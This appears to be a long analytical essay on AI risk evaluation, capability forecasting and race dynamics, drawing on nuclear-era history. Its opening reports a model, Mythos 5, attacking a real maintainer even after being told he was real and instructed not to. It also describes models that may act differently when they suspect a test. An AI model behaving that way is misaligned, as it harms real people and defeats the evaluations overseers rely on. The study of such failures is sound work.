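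Mythos 5 did much worse. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to its notes suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, although when asked separately, it usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

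Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model has remarked that the test is a simulation. Good behaviour under the same conditions deserves less trust, because the model might act differently when it doesn't suspect a test. A tester who wants to know the worst a model can do therefore has to choose between a realistic test that could hurt someone and a sealed one that the model may recognise as a test. The sealed test is still better for the most dangerous capabilities, since a misleading score does less damage than a real attack.

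### Evidence from models already in use

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk assessments three times in 2026, each time judging models that the company already had. The first review examined Anthropic's claim in February that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it in May because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

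The second review covered misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, which makes the criticism more credible.

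If a model is safe because it is too weak to do great harm, its safety record is little guide to the safety of a stronger model, so this kind of reassurance lasts only until the next large improvement. Developers who expect rapid progress need a different argument, about control or about what the model is trying to do. METR found this part of Anthropic's case the weakest.

The third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An early warning that outsiders can confirm only after nearly four months is of limited use to anyone deciding whether to train the next model or weighing proposals to slow automated AI research.

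### Forecasting a model that nobody has trained

Before training a large model, a company can train several small ones and extend the trend. It can predict one quantity fairly well, the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the word that came next)

Models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power for training. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

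Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also warns that loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. The omission is large. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

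A company making a decision about a dangerous capability needs to predict which skills a model will have, and it could not do this from even a correct forecast of loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve.

Trends can also change speed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same private sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that the sample was small. If the acceleration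 is real, anyone who extended the earlier trend at the start of 2026 would have predicted about a seventh of the improvement that followed.

METR follows a trend that is easier to relate to real work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

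chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

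Such forecasts have wide margins of error. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be under about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March her guess already seemed much too low, because METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 per cent range for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to narrow it, although it had just raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original guess, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two are not strictly comparable.

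Some critics doubt that the trend reveals much about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to expecting a model with a 270-hour horizon to replace an employee for seven weeks. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can often try many times and needs to succeed only once.

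Progress also varies by the kind of task. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts. METR's November tests also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

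Success at breaking into a computer is easier to check than success at growing a virus, because an attack works or fails within minutes, while growing a virus takes weeks and can go wrong in ways that nobody records. A decision-maker can therefore forecast the next model's hacking skill with more confidence than how much it will help a novice in a laboratory. In both cases, tests on today's model are a better guide to the least its successor will be able to do than to the most.

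A company can reduce the uncertainty in its forecasts by training in smaller steps and testing after each one, so that each forecast extends less far beyond the last test. This takes longer, and whether the company can accept the delay depends partly on how close its rivals are.

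## Estimating how far the rival has got

A developer that trains its models in small steps gives up time, and it can't tell how much time it has to spare without estimating its rival's progress. The estimate has to cover whether the rival knows of the idea, whether it is working on it, whether it could finish, and when. The chance that the rival will have the capability by a given date is then:

chance it knows × chance it is working on it, if it knows × chance it finishes by then, if it is working on it

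If these chances were 90, 50 and 40 per cent, their product would be 18 per cent. An analyst who treated the first two as certain would say 40 per cent, more than twice as high.

A rival's scientists, factories and raw materials are evidence of its capability, and its orders, budgets and priorities are evidence of its intent. Capability usually changes slowly and leaves physical traces, while intent can change in a single meeting that no outsider hears about. American officials misjudged both in the 1940s. They feared that Germany had decided to build an atomic bomb, but it never made that decision. They then underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build one after Stalin had decided to do so.

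### The German bomb

Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Britain, explained how a uranium bomb could work in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They said they had no information that anyone else had thought of it. But the data were all public, so they thought Germany might already be building one, perhaps in a plant too small to attract attention. They suggested watching the uranium mines under German control, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes.

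Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wanted Britain to start producing an atomic bomb without waiting to find out whether Germany was building one. They argued that no shelter would protect people against such a bomb, so the best defence was to threaten retaliation with another. Preparing the material would take months, and it would be too late to begin once Germany was known to have the weapon. This is a good argument for starting even if a German bomb is unlikely, but it gave no reason to stop while one remained possible.

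The MAUD Committee (1941), which Britain had set up to study the idea, added a little evidence. Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, although the committee concluded that it was unlikely to be of immediate use in war. The committee also thought its own line of work would occur to "any capable physicist". A draft of its report reached Vannevar Bush in Washington in July 1941. According to OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, an official American history, the draft encouraged supporters of a larger American programme and reminded them that much of a leading Berlin institute had been working on uranium since spring 1940.

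American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed, correctly, that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own, but they judged the bomb to be harder and riskier than the Americans did. Around the time the United States moved from research to production, Germany decided that it could not spare the resources and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

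The Germans also judged their rival's progress by their own. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, Werner Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. The conversation appears in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013).

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Its officers could follow Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would expect if he were working on a bomb, and they saw no sign of the industrial plant a bomb would need. General Groves replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not accept this as final. He first wanted a satisfactory explanation for the reports that Germany had enough raw material and for its scientists' early interest in the problem. Groves was right that failing to see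 a project doesn't prove there is none. But his standard was nearly impossible to meet while the war lasted, and, as Wellerstein observes, the uncertainty was convenient for him.

Other senior officials had begun to relax. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies to find German nuclear scientists and records, reached Strasbourg. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that the documents there were "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. At the time he was less sure and wanted confirmation. The Allies had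 complete proof only in spring 1945, after they captured the people and the equipment.

By then the work no longer depended on the German threat. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to prevent a Nazi victory. In *Rotblat Account*, he remembers Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat asked to leave when he learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

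He later asked why others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some colleagues hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how their work would be used.

Rotblat's own departure may have been less simple than he suggested. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that officials pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, and it suited the head of the British mission to remove members who were not British citizens. If Brown is right, even the best-known case of a scientist leaving because the estimate had changed is doubtful. A government that starts a programme out of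 fear of a rival should therefore decide at the start what evidence would end it, because the programme will have acquired other purposes by the time that evidence arrives.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, underestimating its progress toward a bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, and Burr (2009) adds a final forecast, issued after the Soviet test.

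| Date | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953; almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest; most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| 29 August 1949 | *The Soviet Union tests its first bomb* |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The last forecast came three days before Truman announced the Soviet test. More analysis had made the estimates more precise but less accurate. In October the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, but the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which he had sent to Truman in July 1948, called that date only "remotely possible". It gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, which was wrong by nearly four years.

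The analysts had based their estimate mainly on how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich ores outside the Soviet Union, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own. But by 1946 Soviet miners were working usable deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

They did have a strong clue. Early in 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to produce uranium metal, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. Later that year the informant supplied papers showing that three railcars of the calcium had gone to a uranium plant near Moscow.

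The CIA's analysts calculated in June 1947 that this much calcium pointed to two large reactors. But they believed the Soviet Union had too little uranium for such a project, and concluded that the project must be going badly. They should have doubted their uranium estimate instead. Steury suggests that most of them, as scientists, were used to hard data and distrusted reports from secret informants. The office was also busy with other things, and none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

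They had also based their timetable on the American project. Even in their worst case, they assumed that the Soviet Union would move at the American pace from the first small reactor onward, which made January 1950 the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. This allowed too little for German scientists, spies, published information, and the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

Outside the CIA, forecasts varied much more. Gordin finds in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves gave three different ranges in three months of 1945, starting at seven to ten years and ending at 15 to 20. Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks. The physicist Leo Szilard said six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five in 1946. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* claims that most atomic scientists had estimated four or five years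 in 1945, which was almost exactly right, but that officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it.

Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer and less accurate estimates of how long the Soviet bomb would take. Groves knew that his organisation controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He was right that the shortage of uranium and the ruined Soviet economy would slow the work, but he did not allow for Stalin's ability to put the bomb ahead of his people's basic needs without fear of unrest. The physicists came closer partly because they gave less weight to industry, so they were not necessarily better judges of the Soviet Union.

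Many forecasters also failed to define what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. People who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1948. The number looked reliable because so many people agreed on it, but their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted.

### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

After the test, some officials overestimated Soviet progress instead. In October 1949 the US Air Force judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. But the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951, as Burr notes.

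The hydrogen bomb decision rested on a similar assumption. Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, and treated the answer as if it also showed whether they intended to. Bundy writes in The New York Review of Books that Acheson's advisers agreed unanimously that the government had to assume the Russians were going ahead.

The assumption was correct. German Goncharov, a physicist who joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1952, later reconstructed its history in *Thermonuclear Milestones*, which he says relies mainly on original Soviet documents. The physicist Yakov Zeldovich had led a team studying the problem since 1946. In June 1948 the government assigned a second group under Igor Tamm, which included Andrei Sakharov. But the atomic bomb had priority, and only a few physicists were working on the hydrogen bomb, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate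 Studies to Bomb Design*. The Soviet programme of 1949 was therefore much like the American one, a modest theoretical effort on a weapon that nobody knew how to build.

The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme grew quickly in 1950. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that within four days of Truman's order of 31 January, a Soviet committee discussed how to advance the work. On 26 February the Council of Ministers ordered two designs and the production of tritium. The Council wanted a first test in June 1952 and a finished weapon in 1954.

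One of the designs, the Tube, had begun with ideas that spies brought from the American wartime project. Soviet physicists abandoned it around the end of 1953, after proving that it could not work, so Bethe's hope that Moscow would waste effort on the old Super was partly fulfilled. They tested the other design in August 1953, more than a year late, and it exploded with a force of about 400,000 tons of TNT. In November 1955 they tested a bomb based on the same principle as Teller and Ulam's. The Soviet Union was either nine months or three years behind the Ivy Mike test, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Foster had assumed in 1952 that the Russians were level with the Americans, but they were well behind on the design that mattered most.

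Sakharov thought Stalin would not have held back if Truman had. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov was a young scientist in 1950 and did not make policy, but he knew the officials who ran the programme. Bundy also found no sign of Soviet hesitation.

The dates are less conclusive, because the large programme came after Truman's announcement and the records cannot show what Stalin would have ordered if Truman had announced the opposite. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) traces the high priority to the success of the August 1949 test, which would have given Moscow a reason to expand the work whatever Truman did. The Soviet Union would probably have continued its research if the United States had renounced the bomb on its own. Whether it would have accepted a mutual ban on tests is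 much less certain, because neither government ever raised the subject with the other.

### American and Chinese AI

Outsiders can learn some things about Chinese AI more easily than the CIA could about Soviet uranium. Chinese companies have published the weights of models such as DeepSeek R1, so an American laboratory can download and test them. These companies know how to build advanced models and are working on better ones. It is harder to measure how far behind they are, and harder still to know what the Chinese government wants.

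The simplest way to measure the gap is to give both countries' models the same test. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss did this for biology in August 2025, and DeepSeek's model scored only a few points lower in the outside tests. The true gap may have been smaller, since the Chinese models had no extra training, or larger, since a company can keep its strongest model to itself. These results are also more than a year old, a long time given METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete doubles every few months.

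Scores are hard to turn into a decision about delay, so it helps to convert them into time. If both countries' time horizons grow at the same steady rate, the gap is:

lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's horizon ÷ rival's horizon)

Suppose the leader has a horizon of 27 hours, the longest in METR's November report, and the rival has one a quarter as long. The rival is then two doublings behind. That is a lag of about seven months at METR's rate of 3.6 months per doubling, but it would be 14 months if each doubling took seven. The estimate also depends on the test, since a country could be close behind in programming and far behind in biology.

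Analysts can also count inputs, such as the specialised chips used to train and run models. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, estimates that the United States has more than five million of these chips dedicated to AI. Chips limit what a country can do, as uranium did, but an analyst who only counts a rival's chips could repeat the CIA's mistake. If the rival's models are better than its estimated chip supply should allow, the analyst has probably misjudged how many chips it has or how many it needs.

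A lead in models may also matter less than it appears. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thought that AI's effect on a military would depend mainly on how well the military absorbed it. A country with slightly weaker models could get more out of them. Some forecasters, however, expect even a small lead to become decisive if AI progress is fast enough. The disagreement is about what AI will soon be able to do, so measuring today's gap more accurately won't settle it.

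Good Chinese models are evidence of what Chinese companies can do. They don't show that the Chinese government is racing to build superhuman AI, because it could support the same companies to help factories, hospitals or exports. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, since AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

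People who speak of an AI race may not mean the same race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) says that its contributors share no single definition of AGI or of a race, and that two other analysts have counted five separate races between the United States and China. Evidence that China is competing to sell AI to the world, for instance, is poor evidence that it is trying to build a superintelligence first.

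Officials who want to know whether Beijing has joined that race should look for signs that would be surprising if it had not. For example, the government might move chips from commercial uses to one project, or take leading researchers out of public view. Such signs are harder to interpret than a uranium plant because civilian and military AI often run on identical equipment, as two of the volume's contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, point out.

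Another contributor, Sarah Kreps, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which each country is unsure what the other can do, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage objects that speed itself makes developers careless. Events in 1949 also give some reason to doubt Kreps. Truman's announcement ended the uncertainty about the Soviet atomic bomb, and within two weeks Strauss called for a "quantum jump".

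### Making a sound estimate

A useful estimate gives a range of dates for a clearly defined event, such as a Chinese model first passing a particular test. "China will have AGI by 2030" is too vague to check. The range also needs to be wide enough. The CIA's analysts gave both an earliest date and a most probable one for the first Soviet test, but it came ten months before the earliest, because both dates relied on the same mistaken view of Soviet uranium. They might have done better to make one estimate from the uranium and another from the calcium, and to use the gap between the two to judge how much they didn't know.

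Whoever makes the estimate should also name an indicator that would change it, and say by how much. Frisch and Peierls made a good start with their list of mines, purchases and one chemist's whereabouts. Groves never named any evidence short of complete proof that would have satisfied him. A developer that speeds up because it fears a rival could write down what would lead it to slow down again, such as particular test results or the rival's failure to release a better model by a certain date.

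Finally, someone should check whether the analysts have assumed that the rival thinks as they do. Compton expected the Germans to decide as he had, and Heisenberg expected the Americans to fail where he had. One way to check is to write the estimate that the rival's analysts would make of one's own country. A Chinese analyst who read the American commission's proposal of November 2024 for a Manhattan Project to build AGI might have concluded that Washington had decided to race. But the Genesis Mission that President Trump launched a year later had a narrower goal. An American analyst could make the same mistake by reading a Chinese committee's proposal as a government decision.

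## Working out what it would cost to come second

A government that has estimated when its rival might acquire a dangerous capability still has to decide how much that would matter. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called a Soviet monopoly of the hydrogen bomb intolerable. Whether they were right depends on what the Soviet Union could have used the bomb to do without being deterred by existing American forces, and for how long.

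The length of the danger is a matter of subtraction:

period of danger = date the follower has enough weapons to match the leader − date the leader has enough to matter

Suppose the leader tests a weapon six months before the follower, and each country then needs three years to build a useful number. The follower is in danger during the six months when only the leader has a useful number. That period begins three years after the leader's test, so the follower has three years to shorten it by building faster. The follower is in no danger if its existing weapons would deter the leader throughout those six months.

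### If the United States had held back

Herbert York, a physicist who later worked for a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, made such a calculation for the hydrogen bomb in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He imagined that Truman had taken the General Advisory Committee's advice to continue work on fission bombs and the booster but not start a special programme to build the Super, and that the Soviet Union had ignored the American example. He then estimated when each country would first have tested a bomb of several megatons.

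| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1955 | November 1952 |
| Most probable course if the United States had abstained | 1957 or 1958 | Well before the Soviet test |
| Worst plausible course if it had abstained | November 1955 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 |

In both imagined histories, the Soviet Union still tests a bomb of a few hundred kilotons in August 1953, with fusion supplying part of the energy. York thought this would not have upset the balance, because the United States would already have had a bomb about as large. In November 1952 it tested King, a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb. Bethe had first proposed such a bomb as a substitute for the Super, and the government kept it as a backup.

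The Americans would have known immediately that the Soviet bomb burned fusion fuel, and York was sure they would have responded with a large, urgent programme. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's order to the Ivy Mike test. A similar interval from the Soviet test in August 1953 ends in the spring of 1956, York's latest date for the American test. He thought the work would probably have gone faster, because physicists would have had three more years of theory, the results of the 1951 booster test, and fast electronic computers, which were barely working during the planning for Mike.

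York's more probable date for the Soviet test is later than the actual one because Soviet physicists would have had no Mike test to learn from. In reality, they learned from Mike that a much better design existed, and the test's fallout may have held clues to how it worked. For his worst case, York ignored this effect and kept the Soviet test at its actual date.

Even then, the United States would have been between two months ahead and five months behind. York considered a gap of a few months meaningless, since a country typically needs several years to get from a successful prototype to a large number of deployed weapons. The United States had more factories, so it would have done better over those years. Meanwhile it would have had its large stock of fission bombs, which the committee had thought sufficient in 1949, and King for the few targets that required a bigger bomb.

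York also considered the possible gain from restraint, which might have delayed the hydrogen bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. Both were more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors. He gave this much less than an even chance of working, but thought the possible gain was worth a small risk.

The weakest part of the reconstruction is the American date. York assumed that American physicists would have found the Teller-Ulam design about as quickly as they did, but Bethe called that invention largely accidental. A crash programme begun in 1953 could have stalled for years while Soviet physicists found the design by luck. That would have been worse for the United States than York's worst plausible case, and deterrence would then have depended on whether fission bombs could stand in for hydrogen bombs. Churchill saw "an immense gulf" between the two, in a 1955 speech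 that Bundy quotes in The New York Review of Books. The gulf in destructive power was real, but to deter Moscow the United States needed only to be able to do unacceptable damage in reply, and a large stock of fission bombs could probably have done that.

York knew the Soviet dates, which Truman did not have. His reconstruction is good evidence that the United States could have waited safely, but weaker evidence that anyone could have been sure of that in January 1950. Truman's advisers could still have done the American part of the calculation, because the government knew how many fission bombs it had and how fast it could make more. Nobody combined those figures with the time the Soviet Union would need to get from a test to an arsenal.

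### Strauss's fear and Bundy's objection

Lewis Strauss believed that Truman had decided "in the very nick of time". If the United States had waited for a Soviet test before starting, he wrote, there was "no reason to believe that we would have been accorded time" to match it. Bundy, who quotes him in The New York Review of Books, calls this "almost surely nonsense". The Soviet bomb of August 1953 came less than a year after the American Mike test but had about one twenty-sixth of its force. For Strauss to be right, the Soviet Union would have had to turn one test into an arsenal, and then use it or threaten to before the Americans could respond, despite the bombs the United States already had.

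Bundy's own objection to York is that a president who had unilaterally renounced the hydrogen bomb would have suffered most politically at home if the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough. He is probably right. In August 1953 Americans would have heard that the Russians had a hydrogen bomb and that their own government had chosen not to build one, and few would have been reassured to learn that King was just as powerful.

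But the objection is about the harm to a leader of coming second, which can be far greater than the harm to the country. The two are connected, because a frightened Congress can force a reckless programme on a government, and nervous allies can look for protection elsewhere, as Gordon Dean feared they would. A government can reduce this harm by explaining beforehand why it could safely wait. Truman had ruled that out by keeping the debate secret.

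### How far the comparison with AI holds

York's answer depended on particular facts about hydrogen bombs, so it doesn't automatically apply to AI. Hatz found in her review that scholars usually justify the nuclear comparison by the scale of the possible harm, the mix of civilian and military uses, and the importance of both technologies to national power. They also list large differences: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes much faster, and governments have never agreed about its dangers as widely as they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

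Hatz argues that comparing AI to the bomb is still useful. The comparison gives people a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, offers warnings from failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. None of these uses requires a close resemblance. Working out what would be lost by coming second does, because a single difference can change the answer.

The warning York relied on is less certain in AI. Everyone with the right instruments knew about a large nuclear test within days, but a developer can train a model and use it privately for months. The delay between a prototype and an arsenal may also be shorter, because a trained model is easy to copy. But a follower in AI can often catch up cheaply by studying published work, training on the leader's outputs or stealing the weights. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, so each can already deter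 the other. The case for racing depends heavily on whether AI could take that deterrent away.

### The argument from a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", a passage that Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take as their target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, break the argument for racing into four premises:

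1. Somebody could build AGI soon.
2. A country that controlled AGI while its rivals did not could dominate them.
3. A country's safety and prosperity therefore depend on who gets that power.
4. A rival is already racing to AGI or probably will.

The second premise makes this race different from ordinary competition. If a lead in AI brought only a richer economy and better weapons, the follower could tolerate being behind and catch up later.

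*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a lead might become permanent. In its scenario, an AI system does research as well as the best human scientists and a hundred times as fast. Its owner makes 10,000 copies and has them design better AI. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. The resulting systems might invent weapons that no rival could counter.

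Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of success. A country might gain a weapon such as a cyberattack that could wreck a rival's power and water supplies but leave its nuclear forces intact. Or it might find a way to locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or to shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. They call the second a "strategic monopoly". A rival that came second would be badly exposed in the first case but could still deter an invasion, while in the second it might never get a chance to catch up.

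Katzke and Futerman argue that the lead would be decisive only if AI improved military power in a sudden leap and also defeated nuclear retaliation. If the improvement were gradual, rivals would keep up, or see what was coming and interfere.

There are good reasons to doubt that both conditions will hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people who expect a decisive advantage often seem to imagine one crucial generation of AI that beats everything before it. A country might instead need to be fifteen generations ahead. They also cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength will still depend mostly on having large numbers of weapons, which have to be manufactured. Rendall and colleagues report political scientist James Fearon's view that submarines and missiles could be protected by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle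 to overcome.

These doubts weaken if AI research speeds up enough. A seven-month lead is small today, but if the leader's research became ten times as fast and the rival's did not, those seven months would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace. The leader would still have to build the sensors and interceptors, install them without provoking an attack, and trust them to catch nearly every warhead the first time anyone used them. It also could never fully test a disarming strike beforehand.

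A decisive advantage therefore seems possible but hard to achieve, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it is. Besides racing, a government worried about it can make its submarines, missile launchers and communications harder to find and disable. That can make coming second less dangerous, whichever country comes first.

### The developers' case for leading

AI companies make a version of this argument about themselves. Anthropic does so in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants its model Claude to have. The company writes that AI may be "one of the most world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in human history" and admits that its own position is peculiar, since it is building the technology (Business Today, 2026). It reasons that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, so developers focused on safety should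 stay at the frontier rather than leave it to less careful rivals.

Other statements combine this with the case for a national lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In October 2024 Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump, who declared the next month that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

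The developers' argument holds only if powerful AI is coming anyway, the company making the argument is more careful than the others, and its presence at the frontier does not speed everyone up.

AI development would almost certainly continue without any one company. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues had already found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. But a company that joins the leaders may make powerful AI arrive sooner, and the lost months could matter if safety research is behind. The premise is also weaker for the companies as a group, because together they largely set the pace, even though the departure of any one would change little.

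The Joint Chiefs' argument in 1949 had the same gap. They were right that American restraint would not keep the hydrogen bomb out of the world, but it didn't follow that the United States had to build it first. York separates the two claims in his reconstruction.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives a reason to expect that governments will not set the pace either. In about four years, he writes, AI models have gone from hardly being able to program to writing most of the leading companies' code, while political institutions have moved far more slowly. If he is right, it matters more who runs the leading companies, and those companies have a reason not to widen the gap between AI and political institutions further.

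Outsiders find it difficult to judge whether one developer is more careful than another. A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, includes a summary of one critic's case against Anthropic. The critic accuses its leaders of quietly retreating from safety commitments and lobbying against strong regulation, and concludes that people should treat it like any other company racing to improve its models. METR judged that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because of the models' limits. Its judgement is better evidence than one opponent's, since METR saw material that the public did not. OpenAI's record shows how competition can weaken a commitment. It promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but reportedly did not deliver it and disbanded the team in 2024, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum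 recount.

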